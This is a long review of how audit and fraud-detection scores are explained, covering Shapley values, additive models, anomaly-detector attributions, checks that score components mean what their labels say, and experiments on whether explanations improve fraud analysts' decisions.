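The researchers tested this shortcut on 120 flagged items. On average, a contribution was within about one point of the figure from 2,000 orders. The top three features matched those from the longer calculation in 85% of cases, and the disagreements were over second and third place, where contributions are often small and close together. Replacing the most important feature with background values lowered the risk by 88 points on average, compared with 10 for a random feature.

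These are good results for faithfulness, because the feature at the top of the list does drive the model's score. But the top feature is nearly always the size of the price deviation, which contributes 69 points on average, while the next largest, the difference in description, contributes 9. Replacing the top two features lowers the risk by 90 points and replacing the top three lowers it by 91, so the second and third reasons on the auditor's screen add about three points between them. As Babarytskyi and colleagues acknowledge, the replacement test mainly confirms that the explanation identifies the one dominant feature. An auditor who can see the price and the group's median already knows that the price is far from the median.

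Using low-risk items as the background makes this worse. Most of them have ordinary prices, so any flagged item will differ from them mainly in price. An auditor choosing among 50 overpriced items might learn more from a background of other flagged items, because the price deviation would stand out less.

The smaller contributions also need careful interpretation. Three of the features (the size of z, its direction and the ratio to the median) come from the same price, and how the credit is split among them depends partly on which ones the trees happened to use. A separate feature that records whether the price is an extreme gets no credit, even for extreme prices, because the size of z contains nearly the same information. So a contribution of zero doesn't mean the item is normal on that feature.

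An odd description usually raises the risk score, because the annotator confirmed such items more often. But an auditor might reasonably count it in the item's favour, since a different product may have a different price. The model predicts the annotator's verdicts, so its Shapley values explain why it predicts "confirm", not why the price is high.

The ranking of reasons can be far less stable when no single feature dominates. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) kept several models fixed and recalculated their Shapley values with five different samples of 100 background records. For a neural network trained on consumer credit data, the most important feature differed between two runs in 43% of comparisons. An office that uses Shapley values should therefore save the background sample with each explanation and run the calculation several times before it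 reports which reason ranked first.

### Hiding the earlier verdict

Confirmed flags become training data, so it matters whether reviewers simply agree with the system. In the first round of labelling, each card showed the language model the screening system's decision and risk score. The language model confirmed 52% of the 50 highest-risk items and 37% of the other flagged items. In a second round without the decision or the score, those rates fell to 42% and 32%.

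Anchoring would produce this result, but the evidence is weak. A difference of ten percentage points is five of the 50 items. The rounds also differed in their reference prices, card layout and order, and they took place in separate sessions, the first with an unrecorded version of the model. The model also confirmed more unflagged items in the first round, four against one in the second, and anchoring on "not flagged" should have had the opposite effect. A shift in a language model's verdicts also doesn't show how far an auditor's would move.

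As an easy precaution, Babarytskyi and colleagues plan to retrain the ranking model only once or twice a year and to audit the accumulated verdicts before each retraining. An office could also have a second reviewer judge a random sample of cases without seeing the score.

### Why data errors have their own signal

A model trained to predict which items a reviewer will confirm can be poor at catching plain mistakes. To test this, the researchers planted errors in the food data, some of which multiplied or divided a price by 1,000, as happens when a clerk confuses grams with kilograms. Screening caught 90% of these errors, but the ranking model caught only 74%. Forcing every extreme price into the ranking recovered most of the missed errors but lowered average precision on the annotated sample from 0.81 to 0.61. Most of that loss came from two heavily weighted items.

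The system therefore shows the learned risk and, separately, a "likely data error" notice for every extreme price, whatever its risk. In a selection of 2,318 purchases of butter, milk and refined oils, 49 had a high risk and 42 had the notice. Fifteen of those 42 would not have reached the queue on risk alone.

The notice is arguably the better explanation, though it doesn't use Shapley values. It gives the auditor three things to check, each of which can settle the case: the unit, the pack size and whether someone has entered a lot total as a unit price. But the notice depends only on how extreme the price is, so a real tenfold overcharge could get the same label as a typing mistake. An auditor should correct the record only after seeing the invoice.

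### Models that are additive by design

An office can also train a model that is a sum from the start. The explainable boosting machine, which Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019), in *InterpretML*, introduced as open-source software, has the form

g(expected outcome) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + selected pair terms f(xᵢ, xⱼ).

Here g converts the outcome to a scale on which effects add up. The software learns each f from small decision trees. It trains on one feature at a time in rotation, with very small steps, so that the order of the features doesn't matter and related features share the credit. Each finished f works as a lookup table. To score a record, the software looks up one number per term and adds them, so the numbers that explain the score are the same ones used to calculate it. Amsterdam used such a model to screen welfare applications.

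The pair terms show separately the joint effects that Shapley values divide among features. In the two-feature example, measured against an ordinary purchase, an additive model with a pair term would show 20 points for the high price, 0 for the odd description, and 60 for the two together. The Shapley values were 50 for the price and 30 for the description. The additive model is more useful here because the auditor can see that the combination is the main reason for the score.

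Software for additive models usually centres each f so that it averages zero over the population, as *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data* (2023) describes. An additive model therefore has a background too, even if nobody chose it deliberately. When the outcome is a yes or no, the terms usually add up on the log-odds scale, where a contribution of 1 raises a 1% probability to about 2.7% and a 50% probability to 73%. The method also needs labelled cases, so it could replace the ranking stage of the Prozorro system but not the screening.

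On a dataset of 284,807 card transactions, Nori and colleagues measured how often each model ranked a fraudulent transaction above a legitimate one. The explainable boosting machine scored 0.975, boosted trees 0.981, and ordinary logistic regression, the simplest of the three, 0.979. All ran on default settings, so the small differences mean little, but in this case an office would have lost almost no ranking accuracy by choosing an additive model. Babarytskyi and colleagues did not test one. Since one feature accounts for most of their model's risk, an additive model might well have performed about the same.

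### Should the explanation be built in?

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) is the best-known argument for built-in interpretability. It argues that the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is largely a myth for structured data with meaningful features, which describes most audit data. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. Understanding the results, and then correcting the data, improved the predictions much more. She also points to COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict reoffending. It takes more than 130 inputs, yet a list of three rules based on age, sex and past offences was about as accurate on data from a Florida county.

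Rudin's other main argument is that an explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the model perfectly could replace it. If one explanation in ten is wrong and auditors can't tell which, they have little reason to trust the other nine. Rudin accepts that interpretable models take more expertise and computing to build, and that companies find them harder to profit from. She suggests that, for some high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. Her weaker proposal would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

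The argument about fidelity is weaker against Shapley values than against explanations that imitate the model with a simpler one. Apart from sampling error, Shapley values are correct statements about the model's own outputs, given a background, but they leave out a lot. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, measure this loss by trying to rebuild a model's predictions from its explanations. They average the Shapley values for each feature into a curve, add up the curves, and score new records with the result. On real datasets with related features, Shapley values rebuilt the predictions better than the three other kinds of explanation tested.

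But a sum of one-feature curves cannot represent joint effects. Suppose all four kinds of purchase in the two-feature example are equally common. The rebuilt predictor then gives the expensive purchase with the odd description 75 instead of 90, and an expensive purchase with an ordinary description 45 instead of 30. An additive model that also had a term for the pair of features could reproduce all four scores exactly.

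Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) add theoretical support for Rudin's position in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* They study what a person learns about a model from the explanation of one case, beyond the prediction itself. They prove that the Shapley values for one record don't narrow down how a decision tree of unlimited depth may classify other records, but do if the tree is shallow enough. They conjecture more generally that post-hoc explanations are useful for every case only if the model is already simple.

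Shapley values can still help at triage, where an auditor mainly wants a pointer to something in the record. But she shouldn't use them to predict how the model would treat a similar invoice, or to tell a supplier what would have avoided the flag. Günther and colleagues suggest supplementing explanations with facts about the model's behaviour. The monotone constraint in the Prozorro system is one such fact, but it doesn't strictly guarantee that an overpriced item's risk will never rise as its price falls towards the median. A lower price changes the size of z, but also its direction and the price ratio, which the researchers left unconstrained.

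Rudin's weaker proposal seems the right starting point for a new audit system. An office should ask any vendor of a complex model to report how an additive model performs on the same labelled cases, and choose the additive model unless the complex one is better by enough to matter. Many offices have no labelled cases, so they can't make this comparison.

### Attributions next to the original data

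Shapley values can also explain detectors that learn without labels. Antwarg, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Anomalies Detected by Autoencoders Using SHAP*, applied them to detectors that compress and rebuild records. In one example, a 30-year-old man with no other illnesses is prescribed a large amount of painkillers. The rebuilt amount is far from the real one, and their method shows which other features, such as his age, led to the difference. This helps with a weakness of the simple breakdown, in which an error labelled "amount" may come from another part of the record.

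De Meulemeester, De Smet and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable unsupervised anomaly detection for healthcare insurance data*, applied the idea at Belgium's largest health insurance fund. They summarised nearly 13 million medical acts by 11,851 general practitioners and ran 15 detectors on the summaries. The fund supplied a list of 38 doctors already known for excessive use of certain billing codes. The best detectors ranked a known doctor above another doctor about 82% of the time.

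For each doctor near the top of the rankings, the investigator gets a chart of feature contributions alongside the original data for the most important features. For a category such as location, the investigator sees the doctor's distribution next to that of all doctors, and for an amount, the doctor's figures next to the average, with the distance in standard deviations.

Medical discipline, location, type of act and total billing contributed heavily to one doctor's anomaly score. These feature names give little idea of what the doctor was doing, but the distributions showed mostly orthopaedic work in general hospitals, with billing codes for knee and hip replacements. The investigators concluded that this general practitioner mainly assisted in surgery. They found several others with the same pattern, which the fund's experts had not known about. De Meulemeester and colleagues note that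 the behaviour does not by itself indicate fraud or waste.

The investigators used the Shapley values to choose which of 66 features to examine first, then used the distributions to see what was in them. This is sensible, and it would have improved the Prozorro explanations too, where "difference in description" means little until the auditor reads the description. However, the chart averages rescaled contributions over all the detectors, so the numbers no longer add up to any detector's score, and a large contribution from one detector can disappear if the others don't share it.

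Park and Brociner consider this the closest existing system to their own, but they define the explanation before the ranking, so no model needs explaining afterwards. *A Multi-Indicator Concentration Index for Primary-Care Reimbursement Analytics* similarly proposes an index for Albanian health insurance that is decomposable by construction. The Belgian study doesn't show which approach is better. It was a proof of concept on pseudonymised data and describes only one discovery in detail, and nobody checked whether investigators would have found the surgical assistants just as quickly from the distributions alone.

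## Checking that the parts mean what their labels say

Contributions can add up exactly to the score and still point an auditor to the wrong document, whether they come from a formula or from Shapley values. An office can use its own records and a few deliberate changes to find many of these faults before any auditor sees the score.

| Check | Method | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Change the reference group | Score the same flags against another group that the office would also accept | The main reason changes on many flags |
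| Refit on a new period | Recalculate averages and settings from later data, then rescore the old records | Old records get new main reasons, though nothing in them has changed |
| Drop an indicator | Remove it, refit and rescore | Parts with unrelated labels change |
| Duplicate an indicator | Add a near-copy and rescore | The order of the queue changes |
| Insert an error with a known cause | Change one field in ordinary records | The part named after that field is not near the top |

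A score explained with Shapley values also needs repeated runs, like those the developers of the Prozorro system used to test their attributions.

### Changing the group, the period and the indicators

The £42,000 cleaning payment scored 9 for its amount, 4 for its speed and 1 for the number of payments when compared with all the council's payments to cleaning contractors. Suppose the office instead compares it only with payments for cleaning schools, which average £30,000 with a standard deviation of £12,000, and the other averages stay the same. The amount then scores 1, the total falls to 6, which is below the threshold of 8, and speed becomes the main reason. Neither reference group is wrong, but the label "amount" is incomplete because it omits the comparison. "Large for a cleaning contractor, ordinary for a school" would be more useful. The York index has a similar weakness, since its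 main reason can depend on what the council paid other suppliers.

Testing a new period takes more care, since a supplier may get a new main reason in the autumn simply because it raised its prices. The office should therefore rescore the same spring payments using averages and spreads calculated from autumn data. If many of these payments get a different main reason, the reasons depend heavily on which period's data the office used to fit the score.

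Myrtakis, Tsamardinos and Christophides (2021), in *On Predictive Explanation of Data Anomalies*, propose a stricter test. They distinguish descriptive explanations, which cover only the records a detector has already scored, from predictive ones, which also hold for new records. Their software looks for at most ten features from which a second model can reproduce the detector's flags, and estimates how well that model would do on records it has not seen. Because the software tries 1,800 combinations of methods and settings, the best one will look better than it is, so they adjust the estimate downwards. An audit office could run a simpler test by taking the two parts that account for most of the spring flags and checking whether these alone separate flagged from unflagged payments in the autumn. It should choose the two parts before looking at the autumn data, to avoid a similar bias.

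Duplicate indicators are easy to add by accident. Suppose another payment scores 4 for its amount, 9 for its speed and 4 for the number of payments. Its total is 17, so it ranks above the £42,000 payment, which scores 14. An office then adds the amount before VAT as an indicator alongside the amount including VAT, and the two have nearly the same z-values. The other payment's total rises to 21 and the £42,000 payment's rises to 23, so their order reverses even though the office has learned nothing new about either payment. The auditor would also see the same reason for the flag listed twice, as if it were two separate reasons.

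Dropping an indicator from a plain sum reveals little, because the total always falls by exactly that indicator's part. The check is more useful for detectors that rebuild each record from all its features. If the office removes the number of payments and the part labelled "amount" shrinks on many records, that part was also measuring the number of payments.

### Inserting errors with a known cause

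Suppose a detector has learned that a home-care agency that bills 4 hours more than average usually logs 3 more visits as well. A clerk adds 5 hours by mistake to the record of a perfectly average agency. The detector rebuilds this as the closest record that fits the pattern, which has 3.2 extra hours and 2.4 extra visits. The gaps are 1.8 for hours and 2.4 for visits, so the score is

s = 1.8² + 2.4² = 3.24 + 5.76 = 9.

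The parts add up exactly to the score, but visits account for 64% of it even though the clerk never changed them. An auditor would start with the visit logs and find nothing wrong. Shapley values measured against an average agency would assign all 9 points to hours, because the visits are already average and replacing them with the average doesn't change the score.

Takeishi (2019), in *Shapley Values of Reconstruction Errors of PCA for Explaining Anomaly Detection*, found the same fault when testing a detector of this kind on data with features such as weight and fuel economy. The test replaced one value in a record with that feature's highest or lowest value in the test data. When weight was set to its highest value in one record, the largest gap was on a different feature. Shapley values identified the altered feature better than the gaps did for both kinds of replacement.

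Such changes are easy to make but may not resemble anything a clerk or fraudster would do. *Open ERP System Data For Occupational Fraud Detection* (Tritscher, Gwinner and colleagues, 2022) describes more realistic test cases, produced with a business game. Five players ran a simulated manufacturing company in a real SAP system, software many companies use for purchasing and accounts. An auditing expert showed one player how to commit fraud. The researchers and auditing experts had chosen twelve kinds of fraud, such as paying a supplier inflated prices in return for a kickback, or recording stolen goods as scrap. In some runs the players also recorded genuine scrap, so a scrap entry did not by itself reveal theft. Experts then marked the entries in each fraudulent record that hinted at the fraud.

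The prepared datasets leave out some kinds of fraud, such as sending goods to a private address, because the accounting tables contain no addresses and the records look normal. No explanation of a score built from those tables could help an auditor with such a case.

Tritscher, Krause and Hotho (2023), in *Feature relevance XAI in anomaly detection*, used these data to compare several ways of calculating contributions. They trained a detector on 32,337 records from a run without fraud and explained 86 fraudulent records from another run. They then measured how well each explanation ranked expert-marked features above the others, on a scale where 100 is a perfect ranking. The table shows the results for Shapley values with four backgrounds.

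| Background for the Shapley values | Agreement with the experts |
|---|---|
| The most similar normal record | 56.0 |
| The average of the normal records | 74.4 |
| Zero for every feature | 82.1 |
| Values optimised for each record | 88.6 |

The detector, the frauds and the attribution method were the same in every row. A similar normal record did worst, though it sounds like the natural comparison for an auditor. Its result was barely better than the 52.3 scored by random numbers multiplied by the record's own values. A much simpler method, which multiplies each feature's value by the anomaly score's sensitivity to it, reached 88.1 without any background.

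Takeishi and Kawahara introduced the optimised background in *A Characteristic Function for Shapley-Value-Based Attribution of Anomaly Scores* (2020). To measure how much a feature matters, their method keeps that feature at its real value and adjusts the others to make the anomaly score as low as possible while staying close to the original record. This is close to searching for a normal version of the record. But when Tritscher, Krause and Hotho applied the method to photographs of damaged wire mesh, the optimised images still showed the damage even though the detector scored them as normal, so the method had found a blind spot in the detector. The same could happen with accounting records, where it would be much harder to notice.

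These are some of the best tests of attributions for accounting fraud, but they are small. By the published counts, the 86 records come from only about 11 separate frauds, all committed by one player in one simulated year. The researchers also chose a run on which their detector worked well, so that its mistakes would not obscure the quality of the explanations. The same group reports in its code repository, *explainable ERP fraud detection*, that good detection does not necessarily mean good explanations, so an office can't infer one from the other.

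### How many features before a judgement?

A correct ranking of features is only useful if the reviewer can make a decision after seeing a few of them. Siddiqui, Fern and colleagues (2015), in *Sequential Feature Explanations for Anomaly Detection*, measured this with a simulated analyst. They trained a model on records whose true status was known to estimate, from any subset of features, the probability that a record was normal. They gave it the features of an anomaly one at a time, in the order the explanation recommended. The score is the number of features needed before the estimated probability of "normal" falls to a threshold, averaged over thresholds of 10%, 20% and 30%. If the probability goes from 60% to 25% to 8%, the count is two at the 30% threshold and three at the other two, for an average of about 2.7.

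The experiment used more than 10,000 test sets made from seven public datasets, each with between 3 and 11 features. One ordering starts with the features that look most abnormal on their own, and the other starts with those whose removal makes the record look most normal. Both beat a random order, but the first was significantly better than the second on four of the seven datasets and never significantly worse. On a separate set of about 620,000 network connections with 41 features, the simulated analyst needed about one feature on average to recognise an intrusion.

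The study also distinguishes bad explanations from bad detectors. Siddiqui and colleagues replaced the detector with the simulated analyst's own probabilities and ordered the features again. If the analyst then needs far fewer features, the detector's scores depended on the wrong things, and a better attribution method would not have helped.

However, the simulated analyst learned from labelled anomalies, which few audit offices have, and the measure covers only true anomalies. Siddiqui and colleagues accept that showing features in order may not help an analyst clear a normal record faster. Most triage work is clearing normal records, so a short list of reasons for the true anomalies would save an audit office less time than these results suggest.

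### Two ordinary values that are strange together

In most of those datasets, taking account of how features combine made little difference. It can matter a great deal when two indicators normally move together. Suppose that hours billed and visits logged have a correlation of 0.9 across home-care agencies. Agency A is 3 standard deviations above average on both. Agency B is 1 above average on hours and 1 below average on visits. The squared Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual a record is while allowing for the correlation ρ:

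D² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²).

This gives (9 − 16.2 + 9)/0.19, or about 9.5, for A and (1 + 1.8 + 1)/0.19, or 20, for B. If both indicators follow bell curves, about one agency in 114 is at least as unusual as A, and about one in 22,000 is at least as unusual as B. A score that adds the squared distances separately gives A 18 and B 2, so it ranks them in the wrong order and would probably never flag B.

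No single part explains B either. Its hours and visits are each ordinary, and if the office drops either one, the squared distance falls from 20 to 1. B is unusual because it billed for so many hours with so few visits. The office can show this by adding a component for "hours relative to visits". The difference between the two z-values is 2, and its standard deviation is √(2 − 2 × 0.9), or about 0.45, so B is 4.5 standard deviations from average on this component. The auditor can check this reason against timesheets. An office can't add a component for every pair, since 20 indicators have 190 pairs, but it can add one where the work itself links two quantities.

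B is also an exception to the finding that the most abnormal features should come first. Suppose B has a third indicator, unrelated to hours and visits, that is 2 standard deviations above average. It would come first because it is the most unusual on its own, but removing it lowers the squared distance by only 4, while removing hours or visits lowers it by 19.

*Witnesses Explain Anomalies* (Diop, 2026) presents a detector that searches for such combinations automatically. It draws 1,024 random directions, each a weighted mix of the features, and measures how far each record lies from the median along each one. The directions in which a record is extreme are its "witnesses". A mix close to "hours minus visits" would be a witness for B. A feature's contribution depends on its weight in the witnesses and on how far the record's value for that feature is from the median.

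Diop tested the contributions on artificial records with 50, 100 or 200 correlated features, after altering three or six known features in each anomaly. When the alterations were large shifts in individual features, the contributions ranked an altered feature above an unaltered one about 98% of the time, compared with 97% for ECOD, which adds up tail probabilities one feature at a time, and 89% for Shapley values. When the alterations broke a correlation but left each value nearly normal, the new detector ranked an anomaly above a normal record 91% of the time, compared with 53% for ECOD, where chance would give 50%.

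This is strong evidence that feature-by-feature scores miss cases like B. But even the new detector was poor at identifying the features responsible. It ranked an altered feature above an unaltered one only 66% to 68% of the time, compared with 64% for ECOD and 63% for Shapley values. At 68%, with three of 100 features altered, an altered feature ranks behind about 31 unaltered ones on average, so an auditor who saw only the top five could easily miss it. Diop also reports better faithfulness than Shapley values on 33 real datasets, but acknowledges that this test only checks agreement with the detector's own score.

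### A plausible story about award 66

When nobody knows the true cause of a flag, evaluators risk inferring one from the flagged record itself. Li, Kaplan and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Outlier Detection in Audit Analytics*, ran eight detectors on contract data from the US Department of Health and Human Services. They had no confirmed irregularities to test against, so they labelled the five highest-scoring awards from each detector, 18 different awards in all, as the outliers. They then adjusted each detector's settings to find as many of these awards as possible, and four of the eight detectors found all 18.

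That figure measures how well the detectors agree with a list they produced themselves. It would be just as high if all 18 awards were proper. Li, Kaplan and colleagues openly discuss the lack of labels, but they still conclude that combining detectors improves accuracy, which their test can't show.

After the adjustments, five detectors ranked award 66 in their top five. It also had the highest average score, which the researchers treat as confirmation. But when they averaged the detectors' rankings instead of their scores, none of the previous top five awards remained in the top five.

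They then looked up award 66, a consulting firm's contract for administrative support and waste management. The amount obligated, the current value and the potential value were all $96,270. The study calls this a red flag because the current value of an ongoing contract should typically exceed the amount obligated, and the potential value should be higher still.

The obligated amount is what the government has committed so far, the current value includes the options it has taken up, and the potential value includes every option in the contract. If an agency commits the full price at the start and the contract has no options, all three amounts will be equal. The study does not rule out this simple, innocent explanation.

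It is also unclear whether the equal amounts contributed to the flag. One of the eight detectors was a histogram score, which splits exactly into a part for each column, but the study does not report the parts. They would have been hard to interpret anyway, because the columns "Net Obligation Difference" and "Value Above Obligation" each have one formula in the heading and a different one in the description. The researchers also filled blank cells with the column's average, so a part could reflect a value that nobody recorded.

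The same fault can occur with any detector, because people can find a plausible explanation for almost any outlier. If the potential value of award 66 had been far above the amount obligated, an auditor could have found that suspicious too, as a sign of future overspending. Even ordinary records often contain unusual values that could be explained this way. With 20 independent features, about 64% of ordinary records have at least one value in the most extreme 5% for that feature.

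### Writing the prediction down first

Auditors can test a component's label by writing down what the component should predict before anyone opens a flagged record, then checking that prediction in ordinary records as well as flagged ones. For award 66, the prediction might be that awards with three equal amounts contain more reporting errors than other awards. Auditors would first count how many of the department's contracts have three equal amounts. If half of them do, the pattern is no reason to single out award 66.

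For "hours relative to visits", the prediction might be that the agency's timesheets cover fewer hours than it billed. The office could draw 50 records that score high on this part, 50 that it flagged for other reasons, and 50 that it did not flag. A reviewer who doesn't know which group each record came from then compares the timesheets with the bills. The table shows three possible results.

| Shortfalls among 50 records high on this part | Among 50 other flags | Among 50 unflagged records | What follows |
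|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 3 | The evidence supports the label |
| 20 | 19 | 3 | The score finds shortfalls, but this part does not identify them |
| 20 | 19 | 18 | Shortfalls are common everywhere, and neither the score nor the part helps |

If the reviewer had looked only at the 50 records that scored high on this part, all three results would have looked the same, with 20 shortfalls and a convincing story for each. The sample also has to be large enough. If the counts were 20 and 12, the difference would be 16 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about −2 to 34, so the office should check more records before keeping the label.

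## Testing whether explanations improve reviewers' decisions

An accurate label on part of a score can fail to change what a reviewer does. If the label points to a large amount, for example, the auditor may already have noticed it in the ledger or may not know how to check it. Researchers have studied whether people like explanations, whether they learn from them how a model behaves, and whether they decide better or faster with them. An audit office needs to know whether explanations improve or speed up decisions, but much of the favourable evidence shows only that people like them.

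### Reviewers usually like explanations

Lodhi (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Anomaly Detection in Banking Transactions*, showed five people with experience in banking audit and compliance the Shapley values for 20 flagged transactions. The participants rated the explanations 4.3 out of 5 on average. Lodhi concludes that such explanations "measurably improve auditor confidence and decision quality", but measured neither. The study had no one review the flags without the explanations and did not compare participants' decisions with a right answer. The transactions were synthetic, and Lodhi created the anomalies by giving them extreme values on the model's four features, so an explanation that named an extreme value was bound to look sensible.

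The five participants particularly liked having words they could use to draft audit findings, which is worrying because findings need other evidence.

Four fraud analysts at Rabobank, a large Dutch bank, were similarly positive about a different display, rating its usefulness 5.64 out of 7. The display, from Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy's *Case-Based Reasoning for Assisting Domain Experts in Processing Fraud Alerts* (2019), plotted each new alert among past transactions with similar Shapley values, coloured by whether they had turned out to be fraud. In a separate test on the bank's data, a formula took the analyst's place. It calculated the share of fraud among the neighbouring transactions, giving closer ones more weight. Once the display included about 20 past transactions, the formula mostly ranked alerts better than the model's own score did. The display therefore contains useful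 information, but a busy analyst may not read it as the formula does.

Antwarg and colleagues gave experts at a car manufacturer 114 unusual warranty claims, each with a coloured table of contributing features. In interviews, four of the experts said that the table showed them where to look first and that it helped more with complicated claims than with easy ones. The second remark is plausible and worth testing, but every expert in this study had the table, so the study could not compare reviews with and without it.

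A case at the Dutch insurer Achmea shows that experts' approval of an explanation can be weak evidence of its quality. Collaris, Vink and van Wijk (2018), in *Instance-Level Explanations for Fraud Detection*, showed five fraud experts three kinds of explanation for a model that predicts fraud in sick-leave insurance. One listed feature contributions, another plotted how the prediction changes with a single feature, and the third gave short rules extracted from the model. The experts were very positive and liked the rules best. They trusted the explanations even though the three kinds disagreed about which features mattered, and even when the researchers prodded them to doubt. They also mistook the explanations for causes of fraud. One odd condition for fraud was a sickness lasting less than 50 years, which only separated real durations from placeholders for missing values.

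Researchers usually test understanding by asking people to predict a model's output from an explanation. *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019) mentions an earlier experiment in which Shapley-style contributions made people significantly better at this. But auditors don't need to predict the score, because they can already see it. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) cites research in which neither people's success at predicting the model's output nor their own ratings of an explanation indicated how well they did the real task.

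### The same three fraud analysts, tested twice

The most relevant experiments took place at an online retailer. Its model approves low-risk card payments, declines high-risk ones, and sends those in between to fraud analysts. This resembles audit triage, although fraud analysts decide in about a minute and don't read contracts.

In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) had three professional analysts review payments in three stages. The analysts first saw only the transaction data, then also the model's score, and finally also the six features that contributed most to the score. The contributions came from one of three methods: SHAP, which calculates Shapley values; LIME, which fits a simple model around one record; and TreeInterpreter, which adds up the changes in the prediction at each step down the decision trees.

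The analysts were right 62% of the time with data only, 51% with the score alone, and 57% to 60% with explanations. Half of the payments in the sample were fraudulent, so random guessing would have scored 50%. Decisions took an average of 60 seconds with data only, 45 seconds with the score alone, and 43 to 50 seconds with explanations. It looks as if the score made the analysts less accurate and the explanations partly offset this. But the improvement over the score alone was not statistically significant, even at the lenient 10% level that the researchers used.

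The sample was also unrealistic, because half of its payments were fraudulent, compared with about 15% of those that normally reach these analysts. Someone who expects mostly honest customers will approve too many payments in such a sample, and the analysts caught only 25% to 36% of the frauds.

Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same three analysts, the real 15% fraud rate and 500 payments in each arm. They let the analysts escalate doubtful payments to a senior colleague, as they do at work. They also added two sham explanations, one listing six randomly chosen features and the other irrelevant facts, such as the seconds in the payment's time stamp.

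| What the analysts saw | Share of declined payments that were fraud | Share of frauds caught | Seconds per decision | Share escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 30.7% | 48.6% | 79.2 | 5.9% |
| Data and score | 42.0% | 49.3% | 51.3 | 2.2% |
| With SHAP | 38.4% | 38.4% | 67.3 | 3.2% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 37.0% | 40.5% | 65.6 | 2.8% |
| With LIME | 43.3% | 38.7% | 57.7 | 2.6% |
| With random features | 42.0% | 38.7% | 56.3 | 1.2% |
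| With irrelevant facts | 36.5% | 29.9% | 62.2 | 1.6% |

This time the score raised precision by 11 percentage points and significantly raised overall accuracy, from 77% to 82%. The real explanations did not significantly improve any measure of correctness further, and random features did about as well. Taken together, the real explanations also made the analysts significantly slower.

The times include a ten-minute penalty for each escalation. Without it, the averages are about 44 seconds with data only, 38 with the score, and 42 to 49 with the real explanations. The score saved about six seconds of the analysts' own time per payment, and most of the 28-second saving came from fewer escalations. Reading an explanation took them roughly 4 to 11 seconds.

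Amarasinghe and colleagues also estimated financial losses, assuming that a missed fraud costs the retailer three times the value of the payment and that blocking an honest customer costs 0.8 times that value. Losses were 9.5% of possible revenue when analysts saw only the data and 8.9% when they also saw the score, but the difference was not significant. The score helped analysts block fewer honest customers, but they still missed about half of the frauds. An audit office should likewise decide how much worse it is to dismiss a true flag than to open a needless case, because greater accuracy may not improve its work.

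Neither of the two experiments found that explanations significantly improved decisions compared with the score alone, although the experiments are usually contrasted. Their results differ on whether the score itself helps. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe the gain in accuracy from explanations in the earlier experiment as significant, but Jesus and colleagues reported that it was not.

### Confident, but no more accurate

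Real explanations made the analysts more confident, although their decisions were no better. They said they were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone, and of 27% to 36% with real explanations. Random and irrelevant explanations lowered their confidence, and they rated the information on the screen as worse than with data alone, even though the same data and score were still there. So they could tell a sensible explanation from nonsense, but this made no measurable difference to their decisions.

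The analysts' ratings of LIME were also inconsistent between the two experiments. In the first, they were significantly less likely to credit LIME than the other two methods with helping them decide faster, possibly because one feature appeared in 90% of its explanations. In the second, the same three analysts were most confident with LIME and rated its information highest. The two experiments asked different questions, but an office that chose a method by asking its staff could have chosen a different one each time.

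In the second experiment, the analysts worked through the stages in order, from data only to the sham explanations, so practice may account for some of the score's benefit and for the analysts' respectable results with the random features. Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that the analysts got better at ignoring explanations.

The experiment found no significant difference, but explanations may still have made the analysts miss frauds. Each arm had only about 75 frauds, too few to tell. Across the three real explanations combined, the analysts caught about 39% of frauds, compared with 49% with the score alone. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 23 percentage points worse with explanations to 3 points better.

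### Attention is easier to change than judgement

Weerts and colleagues tested Shapley values on 159 people, mainly students, who decided whether a model's alerts were correct. In the first experiment, 102 undergraduates judged ten predictions that a person earned more than $50,000 a year, first without the Shapley values and then with them. They were right 59% of the time without the values and 61% with them. An equivalence test showed that the true difference was probably smaller than five percentage points. This is stronger evidence that the values made little difference than a non-significant result would be, at least for students and a task with only five features.

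The second experiment used school records with 13 features, and 57 people saw explanations for half of their cases. It also found no significant effect, but its estimate was much less precise. The results are compatible with explanations halving the odds of a correct answer or multiplying them by 2.6.

When the display showed a large Shapley value for one pupil's absences, 11 of 29 participants mentioned the absences in their written reasons, compared with 2 of 20 who saw no Shapley values. So the Shapley values drew attention to features that people would otherwise have ignored, but this didn't make their verdicts noticeably better.

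An auditor might gain more from the same pointer than the students did, because an auditor who reads "amount" can request the contract, while the students had nothing to look up. This is probably the best remaining argument for showing the parts of a score, and these experiments barely test it. The argument applies only if the part points to something the auditor would have missed. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that their model picked up the same signals as the analysts, in which case the analysts would learn little from a list of those signals.

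An explanation that points reviewers to some evidence can also distract them from the rest. Weerts and colleagues cite research in which showing people the inside of a model made them worse at spotting its mistakes on unusual cases. In their own experiment, they found no sign that people stopped using features they would otherwise have used, but all 13 features were on one screen. A council auditor's evidence may be spread over a ledger, a contract file and a bank-details log, and she could easily stop after checking the first item the explanation lists.

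### What three reviewers can show

The three analysts were the retailer's entire team, so the experiment is good evidence about that team. The researchers assigned payments at random and each analyst reviewed hundreds of them, so a large benefit would probably have shown up. The experiment is much weaker evidence about how other analysts would respond. In interviews, one analyst reported having stopped using explanations that made no sense, while another reported reading and double-checking them.

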